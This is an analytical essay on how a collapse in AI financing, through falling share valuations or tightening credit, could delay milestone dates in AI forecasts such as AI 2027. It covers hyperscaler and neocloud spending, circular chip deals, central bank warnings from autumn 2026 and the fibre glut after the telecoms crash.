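# How a financing bust would change the dates in AI scenarios

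## What is a financing bust, and which dates in AI scenarios could it move?

Several groups publish scenarios and forecasts with dates for advanced AI, such as the year in which AI takes over programming or AI research as a whole. Those dates depend on a growing supply of chips and data centres, much of it funded by lenders and shareholders. If that funding dried up, the dates might slip by years because developers would have fewer chips for training new models and running experiments. But the dates might hardly move if new owners bought the data centres cheaply and kept them running, as happened with fibre-optic networks after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s.

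A financing bust could stop data centre capacity from growing without reducing what already exists. Creditors could take over every data centre now standing and run each one at full load while nobody ordered the next generation. A milestone one year off might then arrive on time, but one six years off might arrive very late. So one has to ask separately for each milestone whether a bust would move its date, and the answer doesn't depend on whether AI shares are too expensive today.

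A financing bust is a sharp, lasting fall in the money that lenders, shareholders or both are willing to supply for AI. A bad month on the stock market doesn't count if investors are buying new shares again a few months later.

One form of financing bust is an equity correction, a large fall in share prices or private valuations. It means a company must give up a larger stake to raise the same amount of money. Suppose investors value an AI developer at $100 billion before it sells $10 billion of new shares. The buyers end up with about 9% of the company. If the valuation drops to $30 billion, they get 25% for the same $10 billion. The developer can still raise the money, but its existing owners may refuse to give up that much of the company.

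In a credit contraction, lenders refuse new loans, shorten them or demand much higher interest. Suppose a neocloud, a company that borrows to buy AI chips and rents them out, must replace a $1 billion loan next year. If the interest rate on the new loan is 14% instead of 8%, its yearly interest rises from $80 million to $140 million. If no lender will replace the loan, the neocloud must repay the full $1 billion without a new loan or default, even if every chip is rented out. An equity correction mostly shrinks future plans, while a credit contraction can also take a working business away from its owners. A credit contraction is therefore more likely to lead to ownership transfer, in which a bust wipes out investors but buyers keep the assets running.

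### From money to dates

Neither form of bust acts on a date directly. The effect has to travel along a chain:

money → capital spending → compute stock → research compute → capability → date

Capital spending is money spent on lasting assets, here mostly data centres, chips and power supply. It adds to the compute stock, which is all the AI computing capacity in working order at a given time. Developers use part of that stock for experiments and training (research compute) and the rest to serve customers. Research compute helps produce more capable models. A milestone's date is the day capability reaches a defined level.

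At each step the shock can shrink, and at some it can grow. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, have big profits from other business, so they can keep building after lenders stop funding neoclouds. Even where capital spending falls, it adds to an existing stock of compute, so the total falls short of plan by a smaller percentage than the spending does. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and plans to add another 100 within a year. If a bust halves the additions, the developer ends the year with 150 units instead of 200, a quarter below plan but still 50% more than it started with (ignoring chips that wear out). The shortfall also comes late, because it takes time to get from the decision to build capacity to its first use, so this year's new chips mostly reflect earlier decisions.

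The developer then chooses how to divide the 150 units it has. If it had planned to give research 40% of the 200 units, research would have received 80. Keeping the share at 40% now gives research 60, while raising it to about 53% restores the full 80. But a developer short of cash may instead shift chips to paying customers. If research's share falls to 25%, it gets fewer than 38 units, less than the 40 it had before the bust. The same cut in spending can therefore leave research unaffected or set it back by more than a year, depending on how the developer divides its chips.

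Better algorithms are the main complication in the link between research compute and capability. Forecasters account for them with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. For example, three times the training compute and algorithms twice as efficient give six times the effective compute. A bust directly affects only training compute, but it may also slow the improvement of algorithms, because developers need research compute to find and test better ones.

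The final step is to convert a shortfall in capability into a delay. The faster capability is rising, the sooner developers make up the shortfall.

### AI 2027 and the forecasts that followed

A dated scenario is a story about the future that gives dates for its main events. The best-known example in AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as its AIs take over first its programming and then its research. Co-author Eli Lifland summarised the plot in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In his summary, AI is speeding up AI software progress by 50% by early 2026, and the AIs come close to automating coding in early 2027. About a year later, they have improved themselves into superintelligence, which is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task.

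A scenario describes one path, and its date need not be anyone's central estimate. The *AI 2027* team considered 2027 the single most likely year when they published, but their medians (the dates by which they gave even odds) were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. According to Lifland, the team prepared the compute forecasts early and copied them into the scenario. He thought that adjusting those numbers a bit would generally not change things much, but that moving the whole takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. His point about compute applies only to small adjustments, and a bust would be a large one.

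The actual forecasts are in later work by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, which publishes probabilities for each milestone and revises them every few months. The milestone it has tracked most closely is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI. The group first dated it by extrapolating AI's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person a working day. The horizon varies enormously with the success rate and the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that at the end of 2026, on software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas, the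 horizon will be years to decades at 50% reliability but more like hours or days at 90%.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two measures alongside time horizon, partly because nobody knows which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. The new measures are how much AI speeds up programmers and the revenue of the leading AI company. All three measures gave similar dates. The table compares the August forecasts with the earlier medians from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

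| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

The AI Futures Project also compares the pace of real events with the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, with 100% meaning that the two match. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put the pace on quantitative measures at roughly 65% in February, and a July note raised that to about 75%. By August the range was 70–90%. According to the group, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%.

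Then, on November 10, the forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI's own help accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI alone was now speeding up progress 1.7 times. (METR's central figure was 1.9, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.) In the group's reconstruction of the *AI 2027* path, that speed-up comes only around April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision. The group therefore says the AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. This doesn't contradict the 70–90% grade, because that grade averages many measures, including a survey of public attention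 to AI, while the new figure covers one quantity at one company.

The November forecast is mainly about a more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches it when it would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team with no AI. All the authors now think this will likely happen in 2027. One version of their model gives a median of February 2027, while an extrapolation from how much employees say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. An AI that replaces researchers must also be able to do their programming, so the new view implies that an Automated Coder will more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027. Lifland's and Halstead's August medians are therefore out of date, although they remain the group's latest full set of dates for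 the Automated Coder.

Others changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and cannot establish that superintelligence will quickly follow. Tadepalli also argues that more compute for experiments probably contributed to the acceleration. If extra chips produced much of the recent speed-up, a chip shortage in a bust could undo more of it than the 1.7 figure suggests.

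### What the forecasts leave out

Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have been conditional on things going "as fast as is technically feasible". The group concedes that before then it had not been clear whether it was forecasting when milestones would actually appear or when they would appear if nothing slowed the work down, and that its forecasters had not all assumed the same thing. It gives government intervention as an example of what the condition rules out, but doesn't mention finance.

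A shortage of money is not a technical limit, so the forecast is most naturally read as excluding a bust, along with regulation. On that reading, Kokotajlo's November 2027 date includes no allowance for a bust, not even a small one in proportion to its probability, and anyone who wants a date for the actual world has to add one. A reader who thinks a bust is fairly likely can therefore accept the August median and still expect the Automated Coder to arrive later than that.

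This reading is open to doubt. In November the forecasters assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown", which does not rule out a credit contraction, since that would not be deliberate. The model's inputs also already include expectations about spending. Halstead said in August that the input data dated from the previous December and that he had since become more optimistic about AI capital spending. The number of data centres that can feasibly be built also depends partly on the financing available.

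The forecasters already expect a slowdown, though a gentler one than a bust would cause. Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote in February that they expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and the AI Futures Project told a reader that both grow more slowly in the later years of its projections. Anyone who compares a bust with growth continuing at today's rate will therefore attribute to the bust some slowing that the forecasters expected without one.

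Delay here means the difference between a milestone's date with a bust and its date in the same world without one, not the difference between its actual date and a forecast. Suppose a bust strikes in 2027 and the Automated Coder arrives in November 2028, a year after Kokotajlo's August 2026 median. If the technical problems were harder than he thought, and the milestone would have come in August 2028 without the bust, then the bust caused a delay of three months. Nobody can observe the date without the bust, so it has to be estimated. Forecasts also move a lot for other reasons. Kokotajlo's median came forward by about two years between December 2025 and August 2026, and no change in finance is needed to explain the shift.

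A bust could even change the published dates without changing when the capabilities arrive. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's August post, one reader distrusted revenue as a measure because, in the reader's view, much of 2026's AI revenue came from corporate pilots and from computing commitments that suppliers themselves had financed. Such revenue can rise or collapse while capability stays the same. If it collapsed, the extrapolation would give a later date for the Automated Coder even though no model had become worse. The effect on the overall forecast should be modest, since the forecasters give the most weight to the speed-up of programmers.

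A financing bust could move the later dates most. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, most of the computing power behind it will have come from chips already installed or on order, and a bust that year would come too late to remove many of them. In his August forecast, Lifland gave a 50% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after January 2030. If progress is that slow, it will depend on several more years of chip purchases that nobody has yet financed.

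## How is the AI build-out paid for, and how would trouble at one firm reach the others?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle do most of the spending on AI chips and data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the five companies' capital spending from company filings and forecasts. The total was about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, and reached $381 billion in 2025.

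| Capital spending, $ billion | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 figures date from the spring. Four are the companies' own forecasts, and Microsoft's is an analysts' estimate based on earnings calls and filings. The 2027 figures are less certain because no company had given formal guidance for that year. Wachter and Wachter estimated them from signed contracts, leases and product plans. For example, the $285 billion for Amazon, the largest spender, is based partly on its commitments to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with a combined seven gigawatts of capacity, so Amazon's plan depends on those two developers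 paying for it.

Goldman Sachs estimated about the same total for 2026 but slower growth afterwards. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports its estimates of AI-related capital spending as about $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. A constant growth rate between those figures would put 2027 at about $890 billion, almost a fifth below Wachter and Wachter's total, though the two don't cover quite the same spending. As late as November 26, the Bank of England expected AI companies to need more financing in 2027 than in 2026.

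The five companies' 2026 total equals about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with a peak of roughly 1.5% for the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is approximate because the companies report worldwide spending and include items such as Amazon's warehouses. Elon Musk's xAI and four neoclouds (CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda) spent another $38 billion in 2025, a tenth as much as the five. Neoclouds have caused much of the alarm about AI debt, but if they all stopped buying chips, the direct loss of capital spending would be small. Most of the damage would have to come through their lenders, suppliers and customers.

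### Which money can stop first

A financing bust stops new funding but leaves companies with the money they have already raised, so how quickly it affects them depends on how far in advance each funding source pays.

Funding from new shares can stop fastest. A company may spend a year preparing a share sale and have to cancel it after a bad week in the markets, and a company without profits has no cash of its own to use instead.

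Sales of new bonds, which are loans that investors can trade, can stop almost as fast, within days. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If sales stop, a company that sold bonds in June still has the cash in October, and it has to cut back only when the cash runs out or old bonds fall due.

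Neoclouds rely mostly on debt, including loans secured by their chips and customer contracts. A bust can also interrupt projects they have already started. Hoffman (2026), in *AI’s financial Jenga towers start to wobble*, describes deals that combine loans, insurance policies and payments due only when a project reaches a milestone. If transformers arrive late, the milestone slips and the next payment may not arrive, even though the parties signed the contract when credit was easy.

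A hyperscaler can also obtain a data centre without buying it. A separate company, usually called a vehicle, borrows the money, builds the site and rents it to the hyperscaler. Under US accounting rules, the hyperscaler records no lease until the site goes into use, so until then the promised rent doesn't appear among its debts. Meta used this method for Hyperion, its data centre in Louisiana. *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* (Schmedders, 2026) reports that Meta owns 20% of the venture and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%. The vehicle borrowed about $27 billion, around 90% of the project's value. Meta's leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave every four years. If it does, the venture sells the site and Meta pays any shortfall below an agreed price. Since the vehicle has already borrowed the money, a credit contraction would probably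 not stop work at Hyperion, but it could easily stop the next project of the same kind.

The hyperscalers' own cash would be the slowest source of funding to disappear, because it comes from advertising, retail and cloud customers rather than lenders. However, managers can decide in any quarter to spend less of it.

Contracts already signed would slow a cut further. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that the US Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of leases that seven large technology companies had signed but not yet started. It counted over $2 trillion more in guarantees like Meta's and in take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. The Fed added up the future payments without discounting them, so $3 trillion of commitments is a smaller burden than $3 trillion of debt would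 be. Still, the commitments are growing fast. Wachter and Wachter found that Microsoft's leases not yet started rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, with start dates as late as 2031. In a bust, such contracts would keep some construction going, but they would also take cash that the companies could otherwise spend on their own chips.

### One customer behind many loans

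Lenders usually protect themselves by lending to many borrowers. Suppose a fund makes five data centre loans, each with a 5% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about one in 3.2 million. If all five borrowers rent to the same AI developer and fail only when it does, the chance rises to one in 20, even though the fund's average loss is the same.

Real AI loans are more like the second case than one would expect from the number of borrowers. Meta has a second venture, in El Paso, Texas, owned mainly by funds that BlackRock runs. Its vehicle raised about $12.5 billion in bonds. Schmedders points out that the rating agency S&P gave both vehicles' debt a negative outlook when it gave Meta one. An investor who had bought both vehicles' bonds had in effect lent to Meta twice, even though the data centres were in different states and had different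 majority owners.

Neoclouds and developers also depend on very few customers. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the contracts of Nscale, a British data centre company. SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank controls, has contracts for $430 billion of future revenue, mostly from OpenAI, but had not finished any data centres by October. Depending on Microsoft is less dangerous than depending on OpenAI, because Microsoft can pay its rent from its other businesses if AI disappoints.

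Suppliers also connect the firms by financing their own customers. The chipmaker Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave, OpenAI and Anthropic. It has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032 and guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease payments on an Ohio campus for OpenAI, according to Minevich (2026) in *The AI bubble is cracking. Wall Street is nervous*.

These deals are often called circular because the money returns to where it started. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends all of it on the chipmaker's chips. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid for anything. The European Central Bank (ECB) objects that such deals inflate the revenue both sides expect (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Investments in AI developers can also raise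 reported profits. Alphabet and Amazon, for example, own stakes in Anthropic and record a gain when its valuation rises.

A circular deal, in which a chip supplier finances a developer that buys its chips, still adds to the compute stock, because the developer can train models on those chips. A supplier with large profits may keep financing its customers after banks have stopped. But the next round of purchases depends on the supplier's willingness to invest again, and a fall in AI demand would hurt the supplier and its customers at the same time.

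When lenders can't see who has lent how much to whom, they may also charge every similar borrower more after one gets into trouble, or stop lending to all of them. Fed Governor Michael Barr said in a November speech that opacity can make selloffs worse because investors don't know where the risk is.

### Following one failure through the chain

An invented example illustrates these connections. A neocloud borrows $1 billion at 7% to buy chips and repays the loan in five equal yearly payments of $244 million. One AI developer rents all the chips for $400 million a year. Power, staff and the building cost the neocloud $100 million a year, which leaves $300 million to cover the loan payment.

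Then AI shares fall, and the developer can't raise the money it planned to. When its rental contract ends, it renews for only three-quarters of the chips, and the neocloud's revenue drops to $300 million. If running costs stay the same, the neocloud has $200 million to cover a $244 million payment. It will default within a year or two unless it has savings or finds another customer, even though most of its chips are still rented.

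The lender marks down the loan and checks the rest of its portfolio. It finds the same developer behind several other loans, can't tell which borrower will fail next, and raises the interest rate it charges all neoclouds from 7% to 15%. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) uses the same two rates to compare a strong AI borrower with a weak one. On a new $1 billion loan, the first year's interest rises from $70 million to $150 million. If the borrower repays in five equal annual payments, each rises by only 22%, from $244 million to $298 million, because most of the total repaid is the original $1 billion.

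A 22% increase is still enough to stop projects. Suppose a second neocloud was about to build an identical project for a different tenant. It would also have $300 million a year to cover its loan, but at 15% interest it would have only $2 million left after each payment. It would therefore cancel its chip order, even though its own tenant has always paid its bills.

The chipmaker loses a sale when the order is cancelled. If it also owns shares in the struggling developer, those shares lose value, and if it has promised to buy the first neocloud's idle capacity, it owes another $100 million a year. It may respond by investing less in other AI developers. If one of them then cuts its own rental contract, the same sequence could repeat.

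The sequence can also end early. If the chipmaker honours its promise, the first neocloud gets back the missing $100 million, makes its payment and gives the lender no reason to raise prices. While computing capacity is scarce, another customer would probably rent the idle chips. A government might also rescue an important borrower. MacroBusiness' *CoreWeave* (2026), an investor's commentary, argues that CoreWeave itself could probably go bankrupt without bringing down the rest of the AI sector. That seems plausible if CoreWeave fails because of its own debts, but much less so if it fails because its customers no longer want the capacity.

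Real borrowers are more fragile because their margins are thin and their debts and leases can outlast their customer contracts. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School estimates that the Hyperion vehicle has only $1.12 of cash available for each $1 due on its debt. If the second neocloud in the example had to keep the same margin, its $300 million a year would cover a five-year loan at an interest rate of up to about 10.6%, but not at 15%. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract behind it. CoreWeave also leases its buildings for 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter periods, so it must find new customers several times before the leases end.

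### The credit tightening of autumn 2026

Lenders charged a group of AI borrowers more for credit in the autumn of 2026, mainly because they doubted that revenue would cover the cost of the build-out. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that worldwide AI-related debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit.

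The 80% fall probably overstates the change, since June seems to have been an unusually busy month. According to Minevich, companies had issued nearly $236 billion of AI debt by the end of May, or about $47 billion a month. September's total was half that average. But these counts don't match well. The Fed found more than $680 billion of debt issuance for advanced computing by October, already above the $570 billion that Morgan Stanley forecast for AI-related debt in all of 2026.

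Investors were hardest on CoreWeave. In mid-October the yield on one of its bonds rose above 15%, and the yield on its 2031 bonds later passed 16%. Market prices implied about a 63% chance that it would default within five years, though such figures usually overstate the danger somewhat because they include the extra return investors demand for taking risk. CoreWeave's shares lost almost a quarter of their value in a week. According to *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'* (Ma, 2026), CoreWeave's chief executive replied that signed orders were more than enough to cover its debts, and Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that CoreWeave's cost of capital was falling.

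Both sides may be partly right. Rike and Buchanan report that 96% of CoreWeave's debt carries interest of about 7%, thanks to customers with top credit ratings, while buyers of its newer, unsecured bonds want 15–16%. CoreWeave can probably pay for the data centres it has already financed, but it could still find the next ones too expensive to finance. That would slow the growth of compute without reducing the existing stock.

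Other borrowers had trouble too. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data centre campus intended for OpenAI fell to distressed prices. The Nvidia-backed cloud company Firmus shelved a share offering that would have valued it at over $30 billion. SB Energy, which needs $174 billion to fulfil its contracts, put on hold an offering that would have valued it at $50 billion. Nebius, another cloud company, had raised perhaps 20% of the roughly $250 billion that its plans require. By late October the bond investor Pimco had sold about half of the $28 billion of Meta and Oracle data centre debt it had bought.

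The number of postponed projects is weaker evidence of a credit contraction, because projects are also held up for other reasons. At least 47 large US data centre projects had been delayed, withdrawn or officially blocked in 2026, according to Financial Times reporting that Parekh summarises, and Bernstein analysts thought only about 35% of the planned US pipeline was credible. But more than 1,000 communities had also tried to restrict AI infrastructure that year, and Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, points to shortages of equipment and labour and to slow permits. Microsoft withdrew from Nscale's first British site, where the grid isn't expected to deliver power until the 2030s, a problem that cheaper loans would not have solved. If power or permits would have held up a project anyway, a shortage of credit causes little extra delay.

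Borrowing also became more expensive for reasons unrelated to AI. War with Iran and higher oil prices had pushed bond yields to their highest in more than 20 years, and the Fed was raising interest rates. Dan Greenhaus, a strategist whom Ma quotes, saw the selloff as pressure on the riskiest part of the build-out rather than a sign of general collapse, but he doubted that AI companies could keep borrowing indefinitely as rates rose.

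By early December, credit had contracted for weak borrowers, but this was not yet a financing bust, because a bust has to last. Large companies were still selling bonds, and Schmedders attributes the later fall in AI bond prices partly to the huge amount of new debt coming to market.

### Anthropic's share offering

While weaker companies struggled to borrow, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, completed the largest initial public offering on record. On November 19 it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). Those shares made up a little over 5% of the company. The total was about three and a half times the AI-related debt issued worldwide in September. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

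The offering's result is more impressive given its poor timing. That same week, companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value. Nvidia had lost nearly $2 trillion since early October, and Huang had resigned a week before the offering. Anthropic's shares fell below $83 within days, but by December 4 they were about 45% above that price, according to Fortune.

So investors were still willing to buy new AI shares, at least from a company with strong results. Anthropic's revenue had grown by nearly 50% between the second and third quarters, and its operations had begun to bring in more cash than it spent, including on investment. Firmus and SB Energy had no such results. Worldwide AI funding also fell from $239 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $103 billion in the third, according to a tracker Minevich cites. One company can therefore make a very large share offering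 while the others are short of equity.

The offering also affects lenders, because Anthropic rents capacity from other companies. The more cash Anthropic holds, the safer its promises to pay rent and the loans that depend on them. But those companies benefit only if they deliver the capacity. Anthropic has a $45 billion deal with Nscale, which it can leave if a major project in West Virginia falls behind schedule. Nscale had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August and plans for nearly 500,000.

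### Three central banks on the risk

The Fed, the ECB and the Bank of England published assessments in November 2026. The Fed included a section on data centre borrowing for the first time. It found that the largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data centre developers, utilities and the vehicles and private lenders that finance them. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The Fed surveyed 23 market participants in September and October, and 87% named AI as a significant risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the May survey.

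The ECB focused on debts that investors don't yet see, counting over $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, including Anthropic. If earnings disappoint, it expects the full debt behind the build-out to appear gradually on the companies' balance sheets, which would worsen their credit ratings and make further borrowing more expensive. Lichtenberg compares this with December 2007, when Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from its investment vehicles onto its own books. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that even banks with little direct exposure to AI could suffer through their links with other lenders.

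The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and says that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread to another. It also finds that spillovers between markets have been limited so far, despite large swings in AI share prices. This is some evidence against rapid contagion, but it comes from a period in which the biggest customers kept paying and no large AI borrower failed.

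Central banks care mainly about losses at banks, insurers and funds, but the dates in AI scenarios depend on whether companies keep ordering data centres. Construction could stop for three years even if banks absorbed their losses easily. A financial crisis could also ruin many lenders while Microsoft and Amazon kept building with their own money.

### Can the largest spenders pay for it themselves?

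A common reply to these warnings is that the biggest companies don't need lenders. In its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to keep funding much of their AI spending from operating cash flow, the cash their ordinary business brings in before they pay for new assets. Wang and Chen similarly distinguish hyperscalers, which have strong balance sheets, from data centre developers.

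The reply mostly holds for 2026. If the hyperscalers had sold none of the $305 billion of AI-related bonds that the Bank of England expects, and had cut capital spending by the same amount, the five companies would have spent $450 billion instead of $755 billion. This would be 40% less than planned but still 18% more than in 2025. The estimate is rough, since the Bank's group of hyperscalers may differ from Wachter and Wachter's five companies. It is also probably too pessimistic, because the companies could have covered part of the gap by using savings or buying back fewer shares.

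An October estimate in 环球网's *10万亿美元AI狂欢成美国隐忧* (2026), a Chinese news report, puts the technology giants' capital spending at 93–94% of their operating cash flow. If that ratio applies to the five companies, their operating cash flow is about $810 billion a year, just enough to cover the $755 billion. Only about $50 billion would remain for dividends, share buybacks, debt repayments and investments in companies like Anthropic, which would help to explain why companies with so much cash still borrow. The ratio deserves little confidence, though, because the report doesn't explain the estimate, and its forecast of $100 billion for hyperscaler bonds in 2026 is far below the Bank of England's figure.

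The five are also not equally strong. In February 2026 Oracle set up a $50 billion financing programme for its next financial year, when Wachter and Wachter expect it to spend $105 billion. It therefore needs outside money for roughly half of that spending. Oracle is building data centres for OpenAI, so OpenAI would soon be affected if Oracle had to cut back.

A bust could reduce cloud companies' cash flow. Part of it comes from renting computing power to AI developers, some of whom pay with money from investors. If the investors stop funding them, the cloud companies lose revenue just when they most need to replace borrowed money. Managers might also cut spending while they still have plenty of cash, because their shareholders no longer believe that the data centres will pay off. Schmedders notes that if a big customer cut back its plans, several investments could suffer at once without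 anybody defaulting.

Capital spending would be harder to cover in 2027. To pay for $1,090 billion of it from operating cash flow alone, the five companies would need that cash flow to grow by about 35% in a year, with nothing left over for shareholders or lenders. If cash flow grew by 15%, it would cover at most about $930 billion. That is 15% below Wachter and Wachter's estimate, but still more than the five had ever spent in a year.

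## What happened to the fibre networks after the telecoms crash?

In the late 1990s, telecoms carriers raised huge sums to lay fibre-optic cable between cities and under the Atlantic. The bust began in 2000, and several of the biggest builders went bankrupt, but new owners took over their networks and internet traffic kept growing. This episode is the main precedent for the idea that a financing bust could ruin AI's investors without delaying AI. However, the outcome depended on an unusually large surplus of fibre, and some of the figures quoted for that surplus are doubtful.

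*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, attributes the boom to changes in technology and regulation. It dates the boom's start to 1997, a year after a new US telecoms law opened the industry to more competition. Rival carriers then dug up the same streets. Gerena, writing in the Richmond Fed's magazine, describes new trenches in Washington, D.C., next to ones that other companies had dug a month earlier. The mayor eventually imposed a moratorium on digging.

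The carriers paid for much of the fibre with borrowed money. According to Noam (2006), the telecoms industry built up more than $1 trillion of debt worldwide, and its shares lost $4 trillion of value in the crash. Both totals cover the whole industry, so only part of the debt paid for fibre. *The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) puts the cost of the US fibre alone at hundreds of billions of dollars. The telecoms crash is a better comparison for data centres than the dot-com failures of the same years, because the failed dot-com companies had giant share valuations but built very little.

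### Why the traffic forecasts were wrong

Carriers built so much because they believed internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. A US Department of Commerce paper from April 1998 said it was doubling every 100 days, which would multiply traffic by about 12.5 each year, and attributed the figure to UUNET, one of the largest internet carriers. In *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Andrew Odlyzko traced the claim back through its sources. Odlyzko, a mathematician who had studied internet traffic at AT&T's research labs during the boom, found that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not internet traffic.

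The claim had been true for a short time. *Bytes and bits* (Odlyzko, 2002) shows traffic on the main US internet links rising from about 16 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, nearly tenfold a year. Before and after those two years, traffic roughly doubled each year. It was 2,500–4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 and 40,000–70,000 at the end of 2001.

Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko points out in *Internet growth* that doubling every three months means growing 16 times a year, or almost 17 million times from 1994 to 2000. Each of the world's 500 million internet users would then have been moving 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second, and used them for less than an hour a day. Even so, the chief executive of the carrier Level 3 told financial analysts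 in 2000 that fibre supply could not possibly meet demand within the next few years, citing the doubling as proof.

The carriers also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to all long-distance traffic. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Phone calls and companies' private data lines used the rest, and both were growing much more slowly. The table projects each part forward four years at the growth rates that Odlyzko and a colleague estimated.

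| Use | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private data lines | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Total demand should therefore have roughly quadrupled. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* gives the same figure for actual growth. If the internet had grown tenfold a year instead, total demand would have risen about 1,000-fold.

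### How capacity grew 500-fold

Carriers send data through a strand of fibre as pulses of laser light. With a technique called dense wavelength-division multiplexing, they can send many beams of slightly different colours down the same strand, each carrying its own data, and separate them at the other end. So a carrier can multiply the capacity of a cable by replacing the equipment attached to it, without digging another trench.

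This technique improved just as the carriers were laying their cables. According to Odlyzko, the mileage of long-distance fibre grew fivefold from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, and the data each strand could carry grew about a hundredfold. Together, these changes raised potential capacity about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold.

If the popular forecast had been right, demand would have risen about 1,000-fold, and even this much capacity would have been too little. The builders overestimated traffic, but the amount they built wasn't absurd given what they believed.

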